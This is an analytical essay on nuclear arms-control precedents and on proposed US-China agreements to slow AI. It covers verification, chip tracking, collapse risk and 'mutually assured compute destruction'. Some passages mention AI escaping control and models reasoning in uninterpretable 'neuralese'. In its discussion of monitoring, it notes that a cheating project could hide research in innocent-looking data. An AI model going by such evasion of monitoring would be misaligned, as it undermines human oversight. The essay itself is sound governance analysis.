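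States can still monitor each other by satellite after a treaty ends, since this needs no permission. But New START also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its forces from them, and those duties expired with the treaty. Kristensen and colleagues expect confidence in their estimates to fall over time, because they used to work backwards from the treaty's totals to the details. Satellite images are less informative without official figures to check them against. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed preserving some of this monitoring through "cooperative technical means", in which states would agree to let each other count launchers with satellites and other remote sensors, without admitting inspectors.

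Launch notices continued after Russia suspended New START because a different agreement covered them. IAEA inspectors stayed in Iran after 2021 for a similar reason. In both cases, an older, less ambitious arrangement kept working after the stricter one had failed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the older arrangement in Iran's case, is also in trouble. It has no expiry date, and its members meet about every five years to review it. The 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row, even though, as Perry World House notes, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The members' obligations and the IAEA's inspections continue without an agreed document, but repeated failure damages the treaty over time. The five recognised nuclear powers owe the other members good-faith negotiations on disarmament, and as the failures add up,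 those members have less reason to accept tighter inspections or to punish a state that leaves.

Cost and slow production have also restrained the former parties to New START. Kristensen and Korda report that the next American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original budget, and that Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years behind schedule. Crews can load nuclear weapons onto bombers within hours or days, but reloading submarines takes months, and changing the warheads on every Russian land-based missile could take several years. Deterrence restrains them too, because each country can already destroy the other after absorbing an attack, so a few hundred extra warheads would not let either win a war.

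### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

One view holds that arms-control treaties only formalize what states have already decided to do. Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, gives this view some support, noting that at the end of the Cold War the two sides concluded that they needed fewer weapons and then codified the lower numbers. The 1922 limits also suited governments that were short of money. If this view is right, losing a treaty matters little, because the treaty did not cause the restraint.

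What happened after each agreement ended looks like an obvious test.

| Agreement | Ended | First confirmed step past its limits afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | February 2026 | None by early December 2026 | At least 10 months |
| INF Treaty | August 2019 | American missile test | 16 days |
| Iran deal | May 2018 (US exit) | Iran exceeded its stockpile cap | About 14 months |
| Naval treaties | December 1936 | Japan began the *Yamato* | About 10 months |

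What states do after a treaty ends is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems. States tend to leave a treaty when they already want what it forbids, so a later build-up makes the treaty seem more effective than it was. Japan, for example, left the interwar naval treaties in order to build more ships. Slow production can have the opposite effect, because a country may decide to expand on the day a treaty ends but take years to produce new weapons. The lack of a visible build-up in the months since New START expired could therefore reflect either continued restraint or an expansion that has yet to show.

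Better evidence comes from weapons and material that states gave up while the treaties were in force and would probably have kept otherwise. In 1924 the US Navy sank the battleship *Washington*, which was about three-quarters built. Congress might have cancelled some ships anyway to save money, but it had already paid for most of this one. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States under the INF Treaty, Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad, and the United States disabled working missile tubes on submarines.

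Iran's behaviour after 2018 also counts against the view that treaties merely record restraint that states would have shown anyway. Its leaders had the centrifuges and uranium to exceed the agreement's limits at any time, but they held back in exchange for sanctions relief and gradually abandoned that restraint after the relief ended.

Critics of New START have a narrower argument that is harder to answer. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, quotes the American government's position that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so staying within its limits would have restricted only the United States while China expanded. This is an exaggeration, because on the available evidence Russia mostly kept to the treaty's numerical limits. But those limits mattered less without inspections, and none applied to China.

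A treaty seems unable to make countries want restraint, but it can prolong that wish and make restraint more worthwhile. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Russia and the United States designed their current weapons programmes on the assumption that neither would exceed New START's limits. Without that assumption, planners will lean towards the worst case, and the results may not appear until the 2030s. Treaties plainly do make countries more transparent. The two countries did not exchange thousands of notifications a year until they had agreed to, and Russia stopped when it suspended the treaty.

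### How far the lessons carry to AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, developed by private companies, and changing quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

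The closest parallel to an AI training run in arms control is a warhead, since satellites can see neither. Old inspection data on missiles lose their value slowly, because a Russian missile that American satellites counted in 2022 can still carry only a limited number of warheads in 2026. The State Department could still rule out a large Russian breach four years after the last inspection. Data from inspecting a data centre would go out of date faster, because software improvements let the same chips produce a much more capable model each year. Whether anyone could rule out a large breach of an AI treaty years after inspections ended depends on verification methods that governments have barely tried.

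AI models are also harder to eliminate than missiles because they can be copied. Two governments can count the missiles they destroy, and those missiles stay destroyed. A government that promised to delete a model could keep a copy on a few drives, and outsiders could not prove that it hadn't. In this respect, AI is more like Iran's knowledge of enrichment than its centrifuges.

The two restraints on the former parties to New START, slow production and deterrence, would also be weaker after an AI agreement ended. Slow factories have given the United States and Russia months or years to reconsider, but a forbidden training run could start almost at once if the chips were still in place. Deterrence works because extra warheads add little to an arsenal that can already destroy the enemy. But governments that expect an intelligence explosion would highly value even a small lead in AI, so they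 would have less reason to wait and see what the other side did.

Perry World House argues that people overstate some of these obstacles. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement on military AI would not go out of date as fast as the models do, and commercial developers already publish some of their testing practices. Both points are reasonable for an agreement on how armies use AI, but they help much less with a limit on training, because a misaligned or stolen model can be dangerous before any army adopts it.

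Some lessons from nuclear arms control apply to AI even if the technologies differ. It seems wise to put different functions into separate agreements, so that a dispute over inspections need not end the exchange of warnings about accidents. A treaty can also break down over a dispute unrelated to its subject. Russia suspended New START over Ukraine, and in 2024 China broke off nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. Both of China's grievances could also disrupt an AI agreement between the two countries. Taiwan is especially relevant to AI because it makes most of the world's advanced chips.

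## Which AI safety plans cannot work without a treaty?

An AI safety plan needs a treaty, or something close to one, if it depends on rival governments restraining their own AI developers. The main examples are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, the AI 2040 plan, a "conditional" treaty proposed in 2025 and several schemes for a new international agency. The first three need the United States and China to take part, but what those two governments and everyone else would have to do is very different under each.

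### The draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues has 15 articles, many of which give governments some power over AI work in other countries. Governments would cap the training of new models at 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had already built 50 to 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit, and anyone can download many of them. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector present at the data centre, so China could block a medium-sized training run in Texas, and the United States could block one in Shanghai.

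Each government would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips on its territory and move it into a declared facility. It would give a new technical agency a register of the chips, update the register every 90 days and seek approval before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. Clusters of under 100 may be very hard to find, so the search for them would rely on sales records and local police, and each government would depend on its rival to search thoroughly at home.

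Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even to another member. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither AI chips nor the equipment to make them. This is the draft's main incentive to join, because members could keep their chips under supervision.

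The draft also restricts research, since better training methods would let developers reach dangerous capabilities without breaking the compute limit. Governments would ban or monitor work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They admit that a handful of people using ordinary computers to work on a different approach to AI would be much harder to catch.

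A member accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The dispute could then go to the Executive Council, which could order extra monitoring, require the member to give up chips or call for sanctions. But because the council decides by consensus, a finding against the United States or China would presumably need that country's own vote.

A member could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment in that time. Other members could still attack its AI facilities afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond any withdrawal clause they readily found in past treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A small country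 might comply under pressure, but it is hard to see what would make the United States or China give up their clusters and equipment before leaving.

### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project describes its plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, all new AI training would first stop temporarily while governments negotiate. The United States and China would then take joint control of new chips by telling designers and factories to supply only licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would check that they comply.

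Next the two governments would look for existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find 98.5% of them, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and manufacturers have customer records. These chips would go into data centres that the other side could audit. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the plan's co-authors cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Neither figure comes from an actual search, and they measure different things, since a secret project would not necessarily control every chip that the search missed.

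Unlike the draft agreement, the AI 2040 plan lets AI keep improving. Both governments would set a ceiling on how capable models may be and raise it together, quickly at first. In the mid-2030s they would pause the increases near the level of the best human experts and use models at that level to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. Companies would publish their training methods but not the trained models.

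Each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched, so there would be no need to set up a powerful global regulator. But the countries would have to keep reaching agreement, because each rise in the ceiling would require a new negotiation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, accepts this. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the plan to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, rather than to a treaty that leaders sign before going home.

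In the scenario's example of a dispute, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that learn on the job. American regulators think this is too dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that agreements exist to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, and that any procedure acceptable to Washington would tend to be unacceptable to Beijing, and vice versa. One of the plan's authors replied that they would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. Even if it would, the plan has no way to settle a dispute when the two leaders won't talk to each other.

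*Introducing Plan A* treats the participation of other countries as a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary. Those countries would follow the rules and have little real vote, in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. But the plan needs the countries that make chips, and it needs the consent of Mongolia and Canada. It would put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each owner would destroy its own chips if the deal collapsed. Friedman complains that this treats the two hosts as convenient locations instead of sovereign states.

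### The conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would bar developers from training a model above a compute threshold if auditors found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and the paper says it must include the United States and China to be effective. The paper leaves the threshold to a network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Earlier proposals it reviews range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

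The institutes would test models during training, with some access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. If the institutes judged a model too dangerous, the governments would have to make sure its developer paused.

This plan requires less of a government than the other two, because nobody has to move chips or stop publishing research. But it depends entirely on the auditors' judgement, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Two competent institutes could disagree about the same model, and the proposed provisions include no rule for deciding whose opinion would prevail. The institutes also answer to their governments. The American one has a duty to shield American companies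 from foreign rules, which would make it an awkward partner in a decision to halt one of those companies.

The conditional treaty is also the easiest plan to carry out in part without an agreement. Scholefield and colleagues say that countries could require security audits, management audits and reports from cloud companies on their own. A country that did so would have better-run AI companies, but it would not know whether its rivals had done the same, and its companies could use that uncertainty to argue for weaker rules.

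### Agencies modelled on nuclear bodies and CERN

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. This is good evidence that foreign inspectors can routinely monitor civilian industry if the host country agrees.

An AI agreement could copy the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel still built weapons outside it, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues would consider the same record a failure for an AI agreement, because they think a single superintelligence built outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

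Other proposals resemble CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. Scholefield and colleagues describe a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would develop models above 10²³ FLOP. CERN can do its work even if others build particle accelerators, but a joint AI laboratory would end the race only if nobody else could train models above its threshold. It would therefore need the same limits and inspections as the draft agreement, plus a way for its members to share control of the models it develops. The treaty Scholefield and colleagues propose does not exempt such a laboratory.

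An International Artificial Intelligence Organization would rely on trade instead. It would certify countries that met common standards, and those countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. This could work well against a country that needs foreign customers. Scholefield and colleagues note that the incentive would be powerful if leading AI countries such as the United States and China adopted the system. If either stayed out, the certified countries would cut themselves off from one of the two main suppliers of advanced AI.

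The table compares what the plans require. The column on the joint laboratory is an inference from the monopoly that it would need.

| Requirement | Draft agreement | AI 2040 plan | Conditional treaty | Joint laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | US and China first, then nearly every country | US and China first, then countries with major AI programmes or a part in chip-making | US and China at least | Every country able to train above the threshold |
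| Agency | Technical body under a US-China council | None; national regulators coordinate | Network of national institutes | The laboratory and a separate inspectorate |
| Inspection rights | Continuous access to chips; up to 20 challenge inspections per country a year | Auditors in each other's data centres and in chip factories | Model audits; routine or challenge inspections | Access to show that nobody else is training large models |
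| Chip-supply cooperation | Tracking of every new AI chip; approval of equipment sales | Joint control of all new AI chips | Reports of sales and transfers | Tracking of chips outside the laboratory |
| Dispute settlement | Council, by consensus | Bargaining between leaders | No procedure in the proposed provisions | Members must agree on who controls the models |
| Domestic law | Power to move private chips, ban research and protect informants | Power to license chip buyers and make companies publish their methods | Power to audit developers and pause training | Ban on large private training runs |

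### What the texts take for granted

The table omits some of the hardest conditions because the plans say little or nothing about how to meet them. One is that companies will obey. Scher and colleagues suggest that the American government could take control of chips under its constitutional power to seize private property for public purposes, with compensation. If a company challenged the seizure in court, the case could easily run past the 120-day deadline.

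The research ban might face a harder challenge. A 1946 American law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing better training methods would raise the same free-speech question for a much larger group of researchers.

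AI 2040 predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which would lose power under the deal. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* notes that the scenario assumes an American government that acts in its own and the world's best interests, so the scenario doesn't explain how a real government would overcome that opposition.

Taiwan is a larger gap. Its chipmaker TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors used in AI, and most of these probably come from two or three factories. Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining a treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. That precedent helps, but Taiwan would be admitting inspectors who answer partly to Beijing into its most valuable industry. *Introducing Plan A* counts the chip-making countries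 outside the two powers as "client states kept on very short leashes", which assumes the cooperation the plan needs. A blockade or invasion would put the factories beyond the reach of at least one side. The Netherlands matters too, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Smaller countries would also have to trust that the promised benefits would arrive. Under the draft, the Executive Council could amend the agreement without their consent and ignore their recommendations. A country that had given up its own AI programme for a share of someone else's would have no way to enforce the promise. Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have had the same trouble enforcing the nuclear powers' commitment to pursue disarmament.

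Every plan depends on later leaders honouring the deal. If the United States and China signed the AI 2040 plan in 2029, Americans would hold at least two presidential elections before its target date. The draft agreement might need to last for decades. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* reports one co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years.

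The draft agreement also depends on existing models being fairly safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. They warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, with more invasive monitoring. Models have become much better at AI research since then, so a government signing the draft now would probably need those extra controls.

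### The case that nothing weaker is enough

Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a plan fails if it leaves even one capable project running. If only cautious countries stop, others will continue. If governments limit chips but not research, better methods eventually make the limit useless. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

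They reject waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and chips will meanwhile spread to more places. They also doubt that defences could keep up, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources than protecting against them. They would not rely on early AI systems to solve alignment during a short pause either, since those systems might themselves be misaligned or not clever enough.

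This reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts that superintelligence would probably be fatal and that no one is close to making it safe. But it shows only that weaker plans might not be enough, and they could still help. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially.

AI 2040 agrees with Scher and colleagues that a US-China deal is needed but disagrees about what it should contain. It argues that a complete halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that governments should use the time to build somewhat better AI and use it for safety work. It says that people who expect a deal to be stable, and who doubt that more capable AI would help with safety, should prefer the halt. The disagreement is therefore partly about politics. AI 2040 puts more weight on the risk that a slowdown would end too soon, while Scher and colleagues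 are more worried about what AI developers would build during it.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a "great future" at 95% if governments carry out the AI 2040 plan well for ten years. It gives 50% for a cruder ten-year slowdown, with strict limits on compute and no exceptions for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. These are one co-author's guesses, but if they are right, the cruder slowdown would achieve 30 of the 75 percentage points that the full plan would gain over no slowdown. Kokotajlo is less optimistic about the full plan and gives it roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe.

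### Would the great powers sign?

Rodriguez and Cox report that AI 2040 puts the chance that governments adopt its plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Scher and colleagues give no percentage, but say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest working towards a halt through less demanding steps, such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and advance notice of large training runs. Scholefield and colleagues think that the public and politicians may act only after AI has done visible harm.

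The main objection is that a great power has little reason to sign a treaty unless it is losing. *AI 2040* expects China to want a deal because it would otherwise fall further behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that Beijing sees its position this way. It estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. A confident government might not accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect.

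One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up or did not see the danger in being a few months behind. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want one. The country behind may therefore be ready to sign when the country ahead is not. Even if both wanted limits in principle, each would prefer terms that preserved its own advantages, but the AI 2040 plan asks the leader to let its rival catch up.

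Kokotajlo's best answer is that governments should have more reason for restraint with AI than with nuclear weapons. They have little fear that their own warheads will turn on them, but he thinks advanced AI would more likely than not turn on its makers under current conditions. If both governments believed this, each would have a reason to stop, regardless of who was ahead. Both would have to be persuaded, however, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he is not.

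Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American advances. The first step would not need a treaty, but the United States would give up some of its lead before it knew whether China would follow.

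## What happens if an agreement to slow AI collapses after it has begun?

An agreement to slow AI can leave the world worse off than no agreement if it restricts some inputs to AI progress while others accumulate. If chip factories keep running during a pause in training, developers can use several years' worth of new chips at once when the pause ends. They can also use any training methods that researchers invented in the meantime but could not use under the agreement.

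The AI 2040 plan would let both accumulate, and its supporters do not expect it to last forever. *Introducing Plan A* cites the expiry of New START and the short life of the Iran deal as reasons to get everything the two governments want from the agreement within a decade or two. Judging the plan therefore requires considering what happens if it ends early.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

In July 2026 Tom Davidson examined this problem in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The tinder is the stock of chips and unused techniques, which would make an intelligence explosion much faster if one began.

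Under the plan, software progress slows sharply from about 2030 while compute keeps growing. In the plan's supplement, which Davidson quotes, the world's stock of AI compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, or roughly 100-fold (10^2.1) over the three years. One more year at that pace and six at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year multiply the stock by another 10^1.9, or close to 100-fold.

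The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By 2033 there would have been two tenfold increases, and by 2040 four:

- 2033: 5² = 25 times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year takes 365 ÷ 25 ≈ 15 days.
- 2040: 5⁴ = 625 times faster (Davidson rounds this to 600), so it takes 365 ÷ 625 ≈ 0.6 days, or about 14 hours.

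The result depends heavily on the fivefold assumption, because the 2040 figure is its fourth power.

| Speed-up from each tenfold rise in compute | A one-year explosion after collapse in 2033 | After collapse in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 365 days | 365 days |
| 2 | 91 days | 23 days |
| 3 | 41 days | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10 (speed proportional to compute) | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |

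The growth rate has a smaller effect. The supplement gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year for the later period, which would put the 2040 speed-up between about 240 and 1,600 times.

The shortest times in the table, such as 14 hours, are hard to believe. One commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, take a fixed time however many chips a developer has. If 10% of the year's work were like this, the explosion would take about 50 days after a collapse in 2033 and 37 days after one in 2040, so the extra seven years of chips would hardly matter. If only 2% were like this, it would take about 22 days and 8 days respectively. Governments could therefore still have only weeks to respond to something that would otherwise have taken a year. Kokotajlo similarly told 80,000 Hours that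 a developer one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

Techniques would also accumulate, because companies would publish even the training methods that participating governments judged too dangerous to use. A government that broke the agreement could then use any of these forbidden methods. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and knowledge to attempt an intelligence explosion would also grow throughout the 2030s. If any of them might reach superintelligence within weeks, each has a reason to go first, so the buildup of methods and competitors makes a collapse both more likely and more dangerous.

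A complete shutdown of AI development has the same weakness if it spares the chip industry. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter argued that decades of continued chip research during a shutdown could make the eventual explosion so fast that the shutdown would do more harm than good.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The AI Futures Project anticipated this problem, and its plan includes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since signing, which would return both to roughly the compute they started with.

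If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China could each disable the other's new chips in two ways. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each side could also try to seize the other's new data centres in Mongolia or Canada, prompting the operators to wreck the chips. Kokotajlo prefers these methods to a Chinese missile attack on data centres in Northern Virginia, which could start a world war.

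Destroying data centres alone would not be enough. Davidson points out that a country with its chip factories intact could soon replace the chips, and a country with billions of robots could soon replace the factories. The plan therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the other side could also destroy. By the late 2030s, these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy.

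Davidson's first objection to the safeguard is that detection may be too slow. If an explosion takes two weeks, a government that needs several days to notice has lost much of its time to act. The cheating side could meanwhile copy its trained models and research findings somewhere safe, so it would start the next race ahead even if it lost every data centre. It might also have millions of expert-level AI systems looking for flaws in the monitoring.

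The AI Futures Project proposes publishing the research logs of training data centres as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments can read them. Kokotajlo contrasts this with monthly audits, which would give a cheat a month between visits. Real-time logs would be faster, but they help only if someone can recognise the dangerous work in them. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion notes that the plan's transparency supplement concedes that a cheat could hide research in innocent-looking data.

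Governments would also have to agree on what their monitoring showed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, compares AI monitoring with the radar stations that watch for nuclear missiles. A missile launch is unmistakable, but the only warning of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

Even after a clear warning, destroying the cheating side's data centres may take too long. That side could have disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips, and it could fly in troops to defend the sites. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the area around its own data centres. That might work for two countries, but it gets harder with three. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States would have to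 rely on China to destroy the ones it couldn't reach. Kokotajlo accepts that governments would argue over who could destroy what, and thinks it very plausible that they would fail to agree.

### Why a government might not retaliate

Davidson worries most that a government able to destroy its rival's data centres would choose not to. The prospect of retaliation discourages a nuclear first strike, but it would also discourage a first strike on data centres meant to punish cheating. If the United States broke the agreement, China would be reluctant to destroy American data centres because the United States would destroy China's in return.

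China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, which would do immediate and enormous harm to its citizens and companies. Or it could join the race, and both countries would keep their data centres. Destroying the American ones would not help China win, because the United States would already have copied its best models and would keep more of its compute than China would.

China would have good reason to strike only if it feared the race more than the loss of its AI economy. If, for example, its leaders considered a global AI catastrophe ten times as bad as that loss, a strike would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 10 percentage points to be worthwhile. The required reduction would rise as the economy came to depend more on AI, so the threat to strike could become less believable while the stock of chips became more dangerous.

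Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the option is deliberately painful. He does not want governments destroying each other's compute over a tariff, so it has to hurt enough that they would use it only to stop something worse. He also conceded that they might not use it. In his example, a new American president favours AI, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt this, but they think things will probably be fine. They don't want to wreck their economies over a small chance of disaster, so they let the United States go ahead.

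Kokotajlo argues that this would still be much better than the present course, because everyone would have had several years to study the danger and criticise the companies' safety claims. He says the other governments would strike if they thought the risk was high. This is a good answer if they judge the risk correctly, but his own greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous. It also doesn't help much if a government needs a week to decide.

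According to the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, a country whose economy depended less on AI could also trigger the destruction to weaken its rival, or an unstable leader could do it for no good reason. Making destruction easier to order would increase these risks, but making it harder would weaken the deterrent.

Davidson's possible remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy most of two economies. It would also give AI systems control of weapons, even though the aim is to keep humans from losing control of AI.

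### Who would be ahead afterwards?

A collapse would not restore the old balance between the United States and China. Forethought gives the plan's figures for each country's share of the world's compute. Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", beyond its rival's reach, in the same proportions as before the deal.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
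| Before the deal, and in cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 under the plan | 35% | 20% | 45% |

If the agreement collapsed in 2040 and nobody destroyed anything, the United States would still have more compute than China, as Kokotajlo says, but its advantage would have fallen from tenfold to less than twofold. China would also have caught up in software, because companies would have published their methods. Davidson fears that China could then use its industrial strength to become dominant, leaving the world under a single dictator. He still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

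If both sides destroyed the new data centres, the United States would again have ten times as much compute as China, though China would keep the methods and probably the chip technology it had gained. Mutual destruction would therefore improve the United States' position relative to China, so a Chinese threat to punish American cheating looks less believable than an American threat to punish Chinese cheating.

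In 2040, the rest of the world would hold more compute than either the United States or China. A collapse then could start a race among many countries, and a deal between the two would no longer be enough to stop it.

These shares also make the agreement harder for the United States to sign. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that the country would be giving up part of its lead for several years of alignment research, knowing that China would cheat in small ways and eventually leave.

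### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that agreement collapsed, developers could start building again, but construction takes years. They would have no large reserve of unused chips, and most of the software progress would already be in use, so the collapse would cause a much smaller jump in AI capabilities.

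The main drawback is that better software may be more dangerous than more chips. Developers with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in ordinary written language, which people can read. A shortage would push them toward smaller, more efficient models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't interpret. Kokotajlo adds that a safe design might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one. If the stock of chips were growing, developers could have that much within a year or two, but with a fixed stock they would have to accept a tenfold slowdown.

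A secret project can also steal software methods much more easily than a data centre. Davidson would reduce this problem by improving security and favouring methods that work only on very large clusters or on specialised chips that secret projects lack. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that software is also less predictable, since a single new idea could let AI learn from far less data. The reader added that governments would struggle to agree on which research to allow.

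Davidson leans towards freezing chips first because it keeps more options open. Governments could build more compute later if they needed it, but they would be very reluctant to destroy any excess they had already built. Kokotajlo makes the opposite point about reversibility, that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Both are right, because destroying chips is physically easy but politically hard.

The two sides differ little. Kokotajlo called the alternative "very reasonable" and said he would be very happy with a version of his plan that banned new data centres. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a supporter of tight limits on chips guessed that the limits could add 15 to 30 years in many cases, and someone replied that this approach was among about five plans competitive with the published one.

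Another participant wanted to go further and dismantle the chip industry, including the machines that make the most advanced chips, and estimated that developers would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. The reply was that this might be as good as the AI 2040 plan or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more if nobody else had many. The participant answered that spies would probably find the project, and that most of its chips would fail after about five years of use.

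### When is a failed agreement worse than none?

The answer depends mostly on how dangerous AI would be without an agreement. Davidson notes that if extinction is already 99% likely without one, a faster intelligence explosion can hardly make things worse. The objection to an agreement is much stronger if that risk is 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, because the agreement would then have provided the compute for one.

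A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. Let *d* be the risk of catastrophe with no agreement, *s* the risk if the agreement lasts, *f* the risk if it collapses and *q* the chance of collapse. The agreement reduces the overall risk if

(1 − *q*)*s* + *qf* < *d*.

Suppose the agreement has a 50% chance of collapsing and the risk is 5% if it lasts. If the risk without an agreement is 10%, the agreement is worth making only if the risk after a collapse stays below 15%. If the risk without an agreement is 50%, that limit rises to 95%. Kokotajlo thinks AI is more likely than not to escape control on the present course, so on these numbers he could accept nearly everything Davidson says about collapse and still want the agreement.

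But pessimists still have a reason to care about accumulation, because they can choose between agreements. If freezing chips reduced the risk after a collapse from 90% to 60%, and changed nothing else, it would reduce the overall risk by 15 percentage points. An agreement could also end without collapsing. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts the plan would work as written but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop AI development completely.

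### Designing for collapse

The simplest precaution is to limit the stock of chips as well as their use. Under the AI Futures Project's fivefold assumption, if compute grew about sevenfold before the agreement collapsed, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year would take three months. Negotiators could estimate how long governments would need to respond and set the limit accordingly.

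Punishments should start small. A government that can only destroy its rival's data centres will hesitate to respond to anything less than an emergency. If it can also withhold for a week the messages its rival's chips need to operate, it has a milder, reversible option. But governments will be tempted to use mild punishments in ordinary trade disputes, so the agreement would need to specify which violations justify them.

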